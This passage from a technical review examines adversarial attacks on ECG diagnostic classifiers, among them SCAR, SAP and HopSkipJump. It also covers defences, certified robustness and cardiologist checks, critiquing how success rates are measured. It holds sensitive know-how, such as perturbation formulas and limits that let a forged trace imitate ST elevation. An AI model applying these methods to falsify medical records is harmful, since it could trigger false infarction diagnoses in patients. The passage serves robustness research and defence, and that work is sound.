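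During training, *SE-Diff* penalises a generated beat wherever its slope from one sample to the next differs from the one the equation gives. An attack could use the same penalty. It would heavily penalise a zigzag of ±0.01 mV sampled at 500 Hz, because the zigzag's slopes of 10 mV per second are far steeper than any the simulator produces on a flat baseline.

The equation can describe both sick and healthy hearts. Setting a to zero for the P wave removes that wave, and an earlier and wider T wave can lift the ST segment. *SE-Diff* fits separate parameters for each class of ECG, which suggests a stricter constraint that requires an attacker to keep the fifteen parameters within the range for the original diagnosis. That would at least connect the constraint to the label, although the ranges for different diagnoses probably overlap.

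A constraint on single beats also leaves the rhythm unconstrained. *SE-Diff* compares each beat with the simulator over a window from 0.2 seconds before the R peak to 0.4 seconds after it. This window contains no RR interval, and it misses the start of the P wave if the PR interval is longer than 0.20 seconds.

### Counterfactual explanations

The same techniques can also produce a counterfactual explanation, an altered ECG that shows what would have to change for the classifier to give another answer. A counterfactual explanation is meant to change the correct diagnosis along with the classifier's answer, whereas an adversarial example must change only the answer. If a classifier detects AF for the right reasons, changing its answer from "normal" to "AF" should require removing the P waves and making the rhythm irregular.

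Jang, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling AI-ECG using Generative Counterfactual XAI Framework*, generated counterfactual ECGs with StyleGAN2, a network that learns to generate realistic examples. As the AF classifier's score rose, the P waves disappeared and the RR intervals became uneven. Jang and colleagues take this agreement with clinical knowledge as support for their method.

A counterfactual that looks like textbook AF is weaker evidence about the classifier. Missing P waves and uneven RR intervals usually occur together in the real ECGs from which a generator learns, so changing its latent code may produce both even if the classifier responds to only one.

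Some counterfactuals contain changes that do not belong to the new diagnosis. In an example from *ExECG* (Jang and Jo, 2026), the classifier's probability of AF rises from 0.0005 to 0.7712. The P waves shrink and the RR intervals become irregular, as expected in AF. But the waves also vary more in height from beat to beat, which Jang and Jo say is not directly attributable to AF. The example exposes a weakness if this extra variation raised the probability, but the classifier may simply have recognised AF from the P waves and RR intervals. Applying each change separately would help to show which ones raised the probability.

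Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, went further by checking their counterfactuals against real patients. They had trained a network to predict sudden cardiac death from ECGs. To see what it had learned, they encoded 56 individual beats with a variational autoencoder, moved each code in the direction that raised the predicted risk, and decoded the result. They repeated this until the beat reached the 90th percentile of risk, up to a limit of 2,000 times. Yang and colleagues create adversarial examples in a similar way.

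The higher-risk beats had a slurred end to the QRS complex in lead aVL, a feature that Obermeyer and colleagues had not found described before. When they measured it in real ECGs, it predicted sudden death in Swedish data and dangerous ventricular rhythms in American data. In a smaller Taiwanese dataset, the association was similar in size but not statistically significant. If the feature had predicted nothing in real patients, the altered beats would have looked much more like adversarial examples.

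### SCAR, one perturbation for every ECG

Jia and Liao designed their method, SCAR, to fool cardiologists as well as classifiers by imitating disease. SCAR's perturbation is universal, like the adversarial beats of Ono and colleagues, but it is meant for stored 12-lead ECGs and spans the whole recording.

The search looks for a single signal v that raises the average loss over a whole collection of ECGs. It repeats the step

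$$v_{k+1}=\operatorname{Clip}_{0,\epsilon}\left\{v_k+\alpha\,\frac{g'_k}{\lVert g'_k\rVert_2}\right\}$$

where g′ is the gradient after low-pass filtering at 15 Hz and smoothing over 50 milliseconds, and ε is 0.1 or 0.2 mV, depending on the lead.

PGD moves every sample by the same amount, but SCAR divides the gradient by its overall length, so samples with more influence on the loss move further. Neighbouring samples move by similar amounts because SCAR smooths the gradient. SCAR also accumulates the perturbation over many ECGs, so changes that raise the loss on some and lower it on others largely cancel.

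The table gives the full results, in per cent, of Jia and Liao's comparison of SCAR with a DeepFool perturbation filtered only after the search. They created both on a convolutional network (CNN) trained on PTB-XL, then tried them on other networks and databases. The Conv-ViT network combines convolutions with a transformer.

| Network | Database | SCAR | Filtered afterwards | SCAR's lead in points |
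|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN (source) | PTB-XL | 82.46 | 80.27 | 2.19 |
| ResNet | PTB-XL | 58.09 | 16.60 | 41.49 |
| Conv-ViT | PTB-XL | 30.95 | 34.78 | −3.83 |
| CNN | CPSC2018 | 29.20 | 25.26 | 3.94 |
| CNN | Chapman-Shaoxing | 35.38 | 31.12 | 4.26 |

Jia and Liao conclude that constraining the search works better than filtering afterwards, but almost all of the advantage comes from the ResNet. On the other three transfer tests, SCAR averages 31.8% and the filtered perturbation averages 30.4%, though the filtered perturbation does better on Conv-ViT.

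A third column with results for random perturbations under the same limits would have been useful. A smooth signal of up to 0.2 mV changes an ECG substantially, and it might change some classifiers' output on many recordings whatever its exact shape. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of a 29% or 35% success rate on another database is due to the attack.

The table lists a success rate of 82.46% for the source network, but Jia and Liao report over 90% at the 0.2 mV limit in the experiment they used to choose that limit. They do not explain the difference, so this figure is also less certain than the table suggests.

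Transfer also depended on the dataset used to create the perturbation. On CPSC2018, SCAR succeeded 29.20% of the time when created from PTB-XL but only 8.41% when created from Chapman-Shaoxing. Jia and Liao suggest that classifiers learn to ignore small local changes because of the high-frequency noise in Chapman-Shaoxing. Another possible reason is that Chapman-Shaoxing's main labels are rhythms, while PTB-XL's broad classes depend heavily on the shape of the waves. A perturbation designed to cause rhythm errors may not fool a classifier that must also recognise ST changes.

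### Why most successes ended in "infarction"

SCAR does not target a particular wrong label, but 90.2% of its successful attacks changed the label to "myocardial infarction". If that share applies to the 82.46% success rate on the source network, about 74% of all attacked ECGs were changed to this label. An ECG already labelled "infarction" that kept its label would count as a failure, so 74% may understate the attack's tendency to produce this label.

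Jia and Liao attribute the pattern to the physiological constraints, which they think make ST elevation the easiest way to raise the loss. But the filtered DeepFool perturbation had to meet the same constraints, and the errors it caused were spread over several classes, so the constraints alone cannot explain the pattern. A more likely explanation is that SCAR adds the same signal to every ECG and maximises the average loss, which favours whatever single change causes the most misclassifications. On this network, that change may have been something resembling ST elevation.

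Jia and Liao say that SCAR reconstructs the ST elevation of an infarction, and they report that cardiologists found changes below 0.2 mV in the chest leads consistent with it. That is a success if the aim is to deceive people, but it also casts doubt on the assumption that the correct diagnosis stays the same after the perturbation.

### SCAR's limits and the thresholds for ST elevation

*Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, by Mills, Newby and colleagues, sets out when an ECG supports a working diagnosis of infarction with ST elevation. The patient must have new elevation in at least two neighbouring leads, measured at the J point, where the QRS complex ends and the ST segment begins. The thresholds, listed in the table below, are the same as in the Fourth Definition of 2018, as given in *LASSO Regression-Based Diagnosis of Acute ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction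 (STEMI) on Electrocardiogram*. The Fourth Definition was current when Jia and Liao wrote.

| Leads | SCAR's limit | Threshold for ST elevation | Largest change in ST height above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limb leads, V1 | 0.10 mV | 0.10 mV | 0.20 mV |
| V2, V3 | 0.20 mV | 0.25 mV in men under 40; 0.20 mV in men of 40 or over; 0.15 mV in women | 0.40 mV |
| V4 to V6 | 0.20 mV | 0.10 mV | 0.40 mV |

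The last column is twice the limit because ST elevation is measured from the baseline. If a perturbation lowers the baseline by 0.2 mV before the QRS complex and raises the ST segment by 0.2 mV after it, the elevation increases by 0.4 mV. Such a swing over a tenth of a second corresponds to a wave of about 5 Hz, well below SCAR's 15 Hz cutoff.

Even without lowering the baseline, SCAR's limits let it raise a level ST segment to the threshold in every lead except V2 and V3 in men under 40. Suppose a woman's ECG has level ST segments and the perturbation raises them by 0.16 mV in V3 and V4. This is within SCAR's limits and exceeds the thresholds in two neighbouring leads (0.15 mV in V3 and 0.10 mV in V4). If the elevation appears in every beat and is not known to be old, a cardiologist applying the definition would suspect an infarction, and a classifier that gives the same answer is classifying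 the altered trace correctly.

A good classifier should change its answer at around this point. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* describes tests in which researchers gradually raise the ST segment and watch how a model's predictions change. A model that never reported a problem in such a test would be worrying.

Crossing a threshold is not enough for a diagnosis, though. The definition excludes patients with left ventricular hypertrophy or left bundle branch block, and PTB-XL contains many recordings with hypertrophy or conduction disturbances. Birnbaum, Fiol and colleagues (2020), in *A counterpoint paper*, add that normal ST elevation is higher in African and Chinese men than in white men, particularly in the chest leads. A cardiologist might therefore read 0.2 mV of elevation as normal in one patient and alarming in another.

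The pattern across the leads also matters. According to Mills and colleagues, ST elevation caused by a blocked artery is usually confined to one region and often comes with ST depression in other leads. Widespread elevation without such depression points more towards pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) or early repolarization, a harmless variant. Birnbaum and colleagues note that some of the opposite changes in the limb leads are automatic. For example, lead aVR must fall when leads I and II rise. SCAR does not enforce this, so it could raise all three together, which is impossible in a real ECG.

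ST elevation alone does not make "infarction" the right label in PTB-XL, which has a separate class for ST and T wave changes. A cardiologist might put an altered trace in that class, and then both the original label and the classifier's new prediction would be wrong.

### One signal and many heart rates

SCAR may also fail to produce convincing ST elevation in many recordings, because Jia and Liao add the same signal to every ECG and do not describe aligning it with the heartbeats. The ST segment follows the QRS complex, which occurs at different times in different recordings.

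Suppose the perturbation has a bump once a second and the patient's heart beats 75 times a minute, or once every 0.8 seconds. If one bump lands on an ST segment, the next arrives 0.2 seconds later in its beat, and the two line up again only after four seconds. In a ten-second ECG, the bump would land fully on the ST segment in two or three of about 12 beats. In the others, it would distort the T wave, the baseline or the next P wave. Shifting the whole trace up by a constant amount would avoid this problem but add no ST elevation, because the baseline would rise too.

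Jia and Liao show an example in which the perturbation resembles ST elevation. The 90.2% figure is consistent with most other recordings showing the same resemblance or containing only scattered bumps. If most contain only scattered bumps, the network may be diagnosing infarction from evidence that a cardiologist would reject, which would be a real weakness.

Researchers could largely settle this by measuring the ST height in each beat and lead before and after the attack and applying the threshold for the patient's age and sex. If the altered trace stays below the thresholds and shows no other new sign of infarction, the classifier has probably made a mistake. If the trace newly meets the criteria in most beats, a cardiologist needs to read it before anyone counts it as a success. Jia and Liao do not report this breakdown, so the share of SCAR's successes that are real classification errors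 is unknown.

### What counts as an attack

Jia and Liao could reply that adding a signal to an ECG file does not give the patient an infarction. An ECG alone also cannot establish that an artery is blocked. Mills and colleagues write that no single criterion can confirm an acute infarction. The diagnosis requires a rise or fall in troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and evidence that poor blood supply caused the damage. They list many other causes of ST elevation, including high potassium and a blood clot in the lungs.

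*Risk score to predict false-positive ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction* uses the clinical term "false-positive" for patients whose ECGs meet the ST criteria but whose coronary arteries show no blockage or other lesion that would explain the ECG findings. The diagnosis is wrong in these cases, even though the person reading the ECG may have applied the criteria correctly.

If the classifier's task is to diagnose the patient, SCAR is an attack whenever it causes a false diagnosis. The harm could be serious, because doctors can send a patient with ST elevation for an urgent procedure to open an artery before blood test results are available. By the same standard, replacing the patient's ECG with one from someone who had an infarction is also an attack.

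If the task is to read the trace, SCAR attacks the classifier only when the new label is wrong for the altered ECG. If the altered trace meets the criteria for the new label, the attacker has forged medical evidence and the classifier has read it correctly. Making the classifier ignore the added elevation would then be dangerous, because it might also miss the same elevation in a patient with a blocked artery. Protecting the file, repeating the ECG or comparing it with an earlier one would address the forgery without that risk.

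## What tests on public ECG databases show

Most success rates for attacks on ECG classifiers are measured without a cardiologist. Researchers train a classifier on one part of a public database, attack recordings from the rest, and count how often the classifier's answer stops matching the original recording's label. The attack success rate is that count divided by the number of recordings attacked. Papers differ in what they count and what they divide by, and these choices can affect the rate as much as the attack does.

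### Which recordings and answers count

In Han and colleagues' test, SAP made the network misclassify 74% of the recordings it had classified correctly before the attack. If the attack corrected none of the network's earlier mistakes, the network would still have classified about 23% of all test recordings correctly.

Success rates and error rates are easy to confuse. In *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, Wiedeman and Wang attacked an ensemble of three networks whose outputs are averaged, and they contrast its 33.18% error rate with the 74% success rate from Han and colleagues. But the 33.18% is the error rate under PGD (under SAP it was 31.07%), and the ensemble had misclassified 16.18% of the recordings before any attack. By Han and colleagues' measure, SAP's success rate against the ensemble was only about 18%.

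Some of the gap between 74% and 18% is probably because Wiedeman and Wang used a weaker attack. Han and colleagues ran 60 steps against one network, while Wiedeman and Wang ran 20 steps that alternated among the three networks, so about seven steps targeted each one.

Jia and Liao report a "fooling rate" for SCAR. In research on universal perturbations, this term usually means the share of inputs whose predicted class changes, even when the change corrects a wrong prediction.

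Targeted and untargeted success rates cannot be compared without results for each recording. For example, if three targeted attacks each work on 40% of recordings, an untargeted attack that tries all three could succeed on anywhere from 40% of recordings, if the three work on the same ones, to 100%, if they overlap as little as possible.

### Doubtful labels, duplicates and shared patients

Experts disagreed about so many recordings in the PhysioNet/CinC 2017 database that the organisers revised its labels during the contest, using the leading entrants' algorithms to find contentious labels and having experts relabel those recordings. An attack is likely to do best on such recordings, because a borderline ECG needs only a small perturbation to cross the classifier's boundary. If experts are split between AF and another rhythm, changing the network's output from one to the other is weak evidence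 of a flaw in the network. Separate success rates for recordings on which the experts agreed would show how much the disputed ones affect the results.

Duplicate recordings are a more avoidable problem. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training*, Shao, Fu and colleagues balanced the classes by doubling the AF recordings and copying the noisy ones five times before splitting the data into training and test sets. With 90% of the copies going into training, roughly a quarter of the test recordings would have had an exact copy in the training set. A defence that trains on attacked ECGs would therefore have trained on attacked versions of those test recordings.

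When a study classifies single beats, the test set can include people from the training set. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2024) used a copy of the MIT-BIH database with 109,446 beats. Every class, including the 803 fusion beats, is split 80:20 between training and test. Abnormal beats are concentrated in a few patients, so the same ratio in every class would be very unlikely if each patient's beats had been kept together. The database has only 47 people, so nearly everyone in the test set probably also appeared in training.

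Having beats from the same patients in both the training and test sets tends to make a defence look more effective than it is, because the network has learned each person's usual beat shape. It also makes a universal perturbation appear to work on new patients when it has only been tested on new beats from the same patients. PTB-XL avoids this problem by providing folds that keep each patient's recordings together, and *CPR* uses the tenth fold for testing.

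Chen, Si and colleagues also balanced the MIT-BIH test set by repeating beats from the rarer classes. The original set contains 18,118 beats in the normal group and 162 fusion beats, so each fusion beat would appear about 112 times in a fully balanced set. A few unusual beats could move the overall accuracy by several points.

### When ε is not a voltage

*Enhance CNN Robustness Against Noises for Classification of 12-Lead ECG* (Ma and Liang, 2020) divides each lead by its largest absolute value, so that every lead lies between −1 and 1. An amplitude bound of 0.01 is therefore 15 µV in a lead that peaks at 1.5 mV but 3 µV in one that peaks at 0.3 mV. If a loose electrode causes a single 5 mV spike, the bound for that whole lead rises to 50 µV.

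Ma and Liang consider perturbations above 0.01 visible and focus on smaller ones. Wiedeman and Wang also scaled the CPSC2018 leads to between −1 and 1, but tested bounds up to 0.175, or about 0.26 mV in a lead that peaks at 1.5 mV. On the 2017 database, they went up to ε = 100, probably 100 µV, which is twice the height of the smallest normal P wave. Nobody has shown that smoothing keeps perturbations of that size hidden, so accuracy at the upper end of these ranges measures resistance to large changes that may not be plausible.

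Ma and Liang also removed leads III, aVR, aVL and aVF, because leads I and II determine them. As a result, software can undo the scaling and recalculate the missing leads from the perturbed leads I and II, and the limb leads will always be consistent with one another.

Chen, Si and colleagues say that they removed V3 to V6 for the same reason, but those four leads can't be calculated from the others. They may have confused lead numbers with chest-lead names. If they did remove V3 to V6, their network lost four independent measurements and still received four redundant ones.

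### Black-box attacks

An attacker with black-box access has no gradient to follow. Nemoto, Rajapaksha and Perouli (2022), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models*, used HopSkipJump, an attack from image research that needs only the classifier's final answer. It starts with a different ECG, x*, that already gets the wrong answer the attacker wants, and blends it with the original x:

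$$x_{\text{blend}} = \alpha x^{*} + (1-\alpha)x$$

With α = 1, the blend is the other ECG, and with α = 0, it is the original. The attack repeatedly halves the interval to find the value of α at which the classifier's output changes. It then adds small random perturbations to that blend, one at a time, and runs the classifier on each result. The perturbations that keep the output wrong point, on average, away from the boundary, and the attack uses this average as an estimate of the gradient. It takes a step in that direction, moves back towards the original until it reaches the boundary again, and repeats.

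HopSkipJump starts from a signal the classifier already mislabels, so a success rate would be meaningless. The useful measure is how close the altered ECG gets to the original within a given number of queries. On the 2017 database, the median L2 distance fell from 42.8 with 2,500 queries to 19.7 with 15,000. Nemoto and colleagues give no unit, but it can't be the database's stored unit, because a distance of 19.7 over 9,000 samples would then be an average change of about 0.2 µV. That is too small to see, and they describe visible noise. If they rescaled each recording to a standard deviation of 1, the average change was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

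The attack constrains plausibility only through the L2 distance. It draws random perturbations independently for each sample, which favours jagged changes, and an early blend can contain two people's heartbeats. Nemoto and colleagues judged the results by eye. They found that the closest examples looked practically identical to the originals, but that typical ones from the two smaller query limits were noticeably different side by side. They thought typical examples from the larger limits could pass for ordinary noise, and left a test with cardiologists to future work.

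Other black-box tests also provide little evidence about plausibility. *ECG-ATK-GAN* (2021) presents a defence and uses six general-purpose attacks, including HopSkipJump and its predecessor, Boundary Attack. None of the six has a smoothness constraint. Shao and colleagues used a version of Boundary Attack that smooths its perturbations with a low-pass filter. They generated 250 to 300 adversarial examples against each of five undefended networks, then tested defended networks on them. The defended networks classified 88% to 92% correctly.

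Those figures are weak evidence that the defences work. Boundary Attack stops just past the decision boundary of the network it is attacking, so even another undefended network might classify most of the examples correctly. Shao and colleagues could have checked this by testing each of their five undefended networks on the examples made for the others. They did not attack the defended networks directly because such an attack always ends in a wrong answer, but the size of the perturbation it needed would have shown how well each defence worked.

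The number of queries is a practical obstacle, because one attacker would send an online service thousands of nearly identical ECGs. Nemoto and colleagues suggest limiting queries per patient. For live recordings, Ono and colleagues expect black-box attacks to do worse than their own white-box attack, which added only three to five abnormal beats per recording. They conclude that hospital staff with inside knowledge of the classifier are the most realistic attackers.

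### The main attacks compared

The success rates in this table do not rank the attacks, because no two rows use the same constraint and the same denominator.

| Attack | Database and leads | Model | Constraint | What was attacked | Success rate | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP | CinC 2017, 1 lead | 13-layer CNN | Smoothed, ε = 10 (probably 10 µV) | About 750 correctly classified recordings | 74%, partly targeted | Two clinicians |
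| ECGadv, stored files | CinC 2017, 1 lead | ResNet | Penalty on roughness, no size limit | 3,900 targeted attempts on correctly classified recordings | 99.9% | Cardiologists and crowd workers |
| ECGadv, simulated live recordings | CinC 2017, 1 lead | ResNet | Recorder's filters, distance kept between two limits | Unseen recordings at random time shifts | 99.64%, targeted | None |
| Adversarial beats, simulation | MIT-BIH, 1 lead | Beat classifier | Recorder's filters, amplitude 0.19 or 0.40 of a beat's height | Single beats | 65.4% and 56.2%, targeted | None |
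| SCAR | PTB-XL, 12 leads | CNN | 0.1 or 0.2 mV by lead, below 15 Hz, smoothed | Recordings, counted by "fooling rate" | 82.46%, untargeted | Cardiologists, no scores reported |
| HopSkipJump | CinC 2017, 1 lead | Deep residual network | Smallest L2 distance within 15,000 queries | 92 pairs of recordings | Guaranteed; median distance 19.7 | The researchers themselves |

SAP's 74% is the easiest figure to interpret because SAP has the tightest known limit and the percentage has a clear denominator, but the result comes from one network and one database.

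### Defences tested against smooth perturbations

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which researchers attack the network during training and teach it the original labels for the altered ECGs. *CPR*, a December 2025 preprint also by Jia and Liao, compares this with several other defences against SAP on PTB-XL and reports the F1 score before and after the attack.

| Defence | F1, unaltered ECGs | F1 under SAP | AUROC under SAP |
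|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 | 0.687 |
| Median filter | 0.796 | 0.541 | 0.695 |
| CardioDefense (denoising) | 0.801 | 0.384 | 0.629 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.764 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 | 0.774 |
| Training on SAP | 0.795 | 0.712 | 0.856 |

Training on SAP works best and barely lowers the score on unaltered ECGs, but it has an advantage because the test uses the same attack. The median filter's gain of 0.009 is much smaller than the variation between runs. The network with the denoising defence scored 0.148 lower than the undefended network. Smooth perturbations may survive the denoising, which would explain why the defence didn't help but not why it lowered the score.

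CPR splits the ECG into two codes, one meant to hold the P, QRS and T waves and the other the background, and uses a mask to mark where the waves are. In a separate set of runs, adding the mask to an ordinary network gave an F1 of 0.533 under SAP, compared with 0.532 for the undefended network. A simpler way of splitting the codes gave 0.608, and the full method gave 0.613. The knowledge of physiology in the mask therefore seems to contribute little. CPR's training also penalizes changes to the wave code under a one-step attack, so part of its gain may come from a form of adversarial training.

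Jia and Liao also offer a proof that the ideal encoder ignores any perturbation that lies entirely outside the mask. The proof does not cover changes to the waves themselves, and SAP perturbations are not confined to the region outside the mask. A rhythm classifier that ignored everything between the waves could also miss the fibrillatory waves of AF, which appear there.

In the SCAR experiments, a network trained on PGD examples reached 90.2% "robustness" against SCAR, but one trained on SCAR examples reached only 2.98% against PGD, slightly below the 4.1% of a network with no defence. Jia and Liao describe this as a difference in how well the two kinds of training generalise. A simple reason may be that PGD computes a new perturbation for every recording, while SCAR adds the same signal to all of them. A network can learn to ignore one fixed signal without becoming more stable against other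 perturbations.

The 90.2% also needs a comparison, because SCAR's signal transferred poorly even to some ordinary networks. If Jia and Liao reused a signal made for the undefended network, some of the 90.2% would reflect poor transfer rather than the defence. "Robustness" also cannot mean plain accuracy, because a network trained on both kinds of example also scored 90.2% against SCAR but was only 71.2% accurate on unaltered ECGs. If the 90.2% is a share of the correctly classified ECGs, that network classified about 64% of all ECGs correctly under attack.

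### Why a defence can stop jagged attacks but not smooth ones

PGD can produce any perturbation that SAP can at the same ε, so a network that withstood all perturbations within the bound would also withstand the smooth ones. The measured differences are small, and accuracy is mostly lower under PGD, as expected. After adversarial training, Wiedeman and Wang's ensemble had an accuracy of 53.3% under PGD at ε = 50 and 59.2% under SAP. Shao and colleagues' undefended networks had an accuracy of 39.1% under PGD and 42.6% under SAP.

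Some defences filter or denoise the ECG instead of making the network more stable. Such a defence may do very well against PGD even if it cannot remove slow bumps without distorting the ECG, because much of PGD's perturbation happens to be of a kind it can remove.

Amplitude can also affect whether a defence works. Training a network to withstand any change of up to 10 µV gives no reason to expect it to withstand a smooth change of 200 µV, SCAR's limit in most chest leads. Researchers who train a network to ignore changes of that size should also check that it still recognises genuine ST elevation.

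### Attacks must target the defended network

A defence can look strong because the attack was computed for a different network. Shao and colleagues tested this by computing SAP perturbations first on an undefended network and then on each defended network. Wiedeman and Wang's work provides a similar comparison, since they computed the attack on the first of the ensemble's three networks in the preprint and adapted it to all three in the final paper. The table gives accuracy under SAP in per cent, at ε = 50 for the ensembles.

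| Defence | Attack computed on another network, or on one of three | Attack computed on the whole defended system |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian regularisation | 76.8 | 42.2 |
| Defensive distillation | 76.8 | 50.8 |
| Noise-to-signal regularisation | 83.6 | 73.4 |
| Adversarial training | 85.5 | 80.4 |
| Adversarial distillation training | 86.3 | 82.7 |
| Ensemble, no other defence | 16.2 | 3.3 |
| Ensemble, decorrelation and frequency partitioning | 57.8 | 3.9 |
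| Ensemble, decorrelation and adversarial training | 64.8 | 62.4 |

Jacobian regularisation, which penalises networks whose scores change quickly with the input, lost its whole advantage. Without any defence, accuracy under SAP was 42.6%. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the first one's probabilities, which is meant to shrink the gradients that an attacker needs. SAP uses only the sign of the gradient, so shrinking the gradient does not help unless some values become exactly zero. The defences that included adversarial training kept most of their accuracy, although the duplicated recordings probably helped them in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

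Jacobian regularisation may have failed partly because of the units of the input signals. In Ma and Liang's experiments, the same method kept 68% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack that reduced the undefended network's accuracy from 80% to zero. Shao and colleagues copied their penalty strength of 44, but Ma and Liang had chosen it for signals between −1 and 1, and an attack with ε = 10 implies much larger values. If the input values are 1,000 times as large, the gradient per unit is about 1,000 times smaller, and the same penalty has almost no effect.

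The ensemble in the second-last row was designed to have three networks with different weaknesses. Decorrelation pushes each network to learn internal features the others have not learned, and frequency partitioning gives some of them only part of the signal's frequency range. These methods protected the ensemble when the attack targeted a single network, but not when it targeted all three in turn.

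The final paper makes the narrower claim that the ensemble is better at flagging its doubtful answers. Under SAP at ε = 50, it flagged 67% of its errors as uncertain, averaged over all possible thresholds, compared with 17% for the ordinary ensemble. That would be useful in a clinic that refers uncertain ECGs to a doctor. However, the paper tested only an attack meant to cause wrong answers. Its results do not cover an attacker who also tries to avoid referral by making the three networks agree on the same wrong answer.

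### Lipschitz constraints and attacks that are too weak

Chen, Si and colleagues build the last stage of their network from 1-Lipschitz units, whose output never changes by more than their input does. If every score of the whole classifier had this property, no perturbation within the bound ε could change the answer when the winning class led by more than 2ε. But this last stage follows an ordinary residual network, which can magnify perturbations, so the classifier has no such guarantee and its robustness has to be measured.

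Some of the attacks seem to have failed for reasons other than the classifier's robustness. On CPSC2018, accuracy rose from 84.89% without an attack to 86.44% under SAP at ε = 0.1, a difference of seven recordings out of 450. The best possible attack can never raise accuracy, because it can always leave a recording unchanged.

Another attack on the same network confirms that the reported robustness is too high. With 100 steps at ε = 0.01, PGD left accuracy at 84.89%, but MI-FGSM, a related method that adds momentum to each step, lowered it to 61.33%. The network's worst-case accuracy at that bound is therefore no higher than the MI-FGSM result. PGD may be less effective here because each unit in the last stage depends only on the largest of many differences. The unit's gradient is zero with respect to all the others, which leaves PGD very little gradient to follow.

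The headline score for the MIT-BIH database, 91.03% under PGD, also overstates robustness. Chen, Si and colleagues describe it as a summary of accuracy for perturbation bounds (ε) up to 0.3, but their detailed results reproduce it only if the range stops at 0.1 and the formula includes a square root missing from the printed version. The same calculation over the full range gives about 78%, and accuracy at ε = 0.3 was 23.24%.

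A flat accuracy curve can be misleading too. As Shao and colleagues raised ε from 5 to 25, accuracy under PGD fell and then levelled off. Their attack took 20 steps of size 1, so it could not move any sample by more than 20 units, and raising ε from 20 to 25 allowed no new perturbations.

### What a certified radius covers

A certificate avoids the problem of weak attacks, because it is a mathematical guarantee about every perturbation up to a certain size. The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing, for which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an ECG, runs the original network on each and returns the most common answer. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) sets out the calculation of the radius:

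$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p_A is a cautious lower estimate of how often the network gives the most common answer. Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations. If p_A is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 norm below R can change the smoothed classifier's answer, unless the sampling overestimated p_A, which is unlikely.

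The guarantee applies equally to smooth and jagged perturbations, but the certified radius tends to be small on an ECG. With noise of 0.05 mV and p_A = 0.99, the radius is about 0.12 mV. A perturbation of ±10 µV at every sample of a 30-second strip has an L2 norm of 0.95 mV, eight times as large. For a perturbation of equal size at every sample, the certificate covers only about 1.2 µV per sample. Certifying 10 µV at the same p_A would take noise of about 0.41 mV, which is larger than the amplitude of any normal P wave.

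A larger certified radius would not necessarily be better. If a P wave is half a sine wave 0.1 mV high and 0.1 seconds long, erasing it from six beats has an L2 norm of 0.95 mV, exactly the same as adding ±10 µV to every sample. A certificate that covers the second change therefore also requires the classifier to keep its answer after the first, which might alter a cardiologist's reading. A constant offset of 0.3 mV doesn't affect the diagnosis, but its norm is 28 mV, far outside that radius.

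A certified radius therefore does not describe the set of plausible changes, since it includes some clinically important changes and excludes some unimportant ones. *CPR* claims to match the "certified robustness" of randomised smoothing, but the two scores of 0.632 are measurements under one attack. CPR has no certificate, and the score for randomised smoothing is not a certified accuracy. The randomised smoothing score also depends on how well the attack handles the added noise, because the attack needs to average its gradient over many noisy copies.

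### Foundation models

No adversarial test of an ECG foundation model appears to have been published by early December 2026. Recent evaluations measure other properties. *FOUND-AF* (2026) compares how well such models detect AF in unaltered recordings, and the best of them, ECGFounder, reached an F1 score of 99.50% on one database. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines the models' internal representations and how well they generalise. None of the ten tasks in Lunelli and colleagues' benchmark involves an attack.

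In these papers, robustness means resistance to ordinary faults. In *TolerantECG*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a model to handle noise and missing leads. The review *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence* (2026) lists differences between devices, patient groups and artefacts as challenges. In *TRACE*, ECGFounder scored highest on CPSC2018 both with clean signals and under added noise, baseline drift and missing leads.

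Accuracy under random noise is a poor guide to accuracy under attack. In Ma and Liang's experiments, a network trained with noise-to-signal regularisation kept its accuracy almost unchanged under random noise of up to 0.2 on their scale, but PGD with a bound of 0.03 reduced its accuracy from 83% to 30%. Foundation models may be easier to attack in one respect, because the weights of several are public. An attacker could compute perturbations on the public model and try them on a hospital's adapted version.

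## What cardiologists and other readers have been shown

Three teams that attacked ECG classifiers report showing the resulting traces to clinicians. Han and colleagues tested SAP with one medicine specialist and one cardiac electrophysiologist. Chen and colleagues tested ECGadv with three cardiologists and 57 crowd workers. Jia and Liao say that cardiologists approved SCAR's traces. The last column of the table gives a 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result for a sample of that size. The intervals are calculated as if the traces were independent, and each trace is counted once, however many people read it.

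| Attack | Readers | What they saw | Question | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP | 2 clinicians | 250 pairs of original and altered ECGs | Are both in the same class? | Yes for 246.5 pairs on average | 96–99% |
| SAP | The same 2 | 100 pairs | Which one is altered? | 62% right on average | 52–71% |
| PGD | The same 2 | 100 pairs | Which one is altered? | 95% right on average | 89–98% |
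| ECGadv | 57 crowd workers | 600 originals, each with two altered versions | Which version is closer to the original? | Smoothness beat L2 in 81.34% | 78–84% |
| ECGadv | 3 cardiologists | 12 originals and 36 altered ECGs, shuffled | Which of four classes is it? | No altered ECG changed class | Up to 8% could change |
| SCAR | Cardiologists, number not given | Not given | Not given | Approval, no scores | None |

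### Spotting the altered trace

Han and colleagues' readers could sometimes tell SAP's traces from the originals, although the paper calls the two "indistinguishable". The electrophysiologist was right about 65 of the 100 pairs (interval 55 to 74%), which is above the 50% expected from guessing. The medicine specialist was right about 59 (interval 49 to 68%), and that interval just includes 50%.

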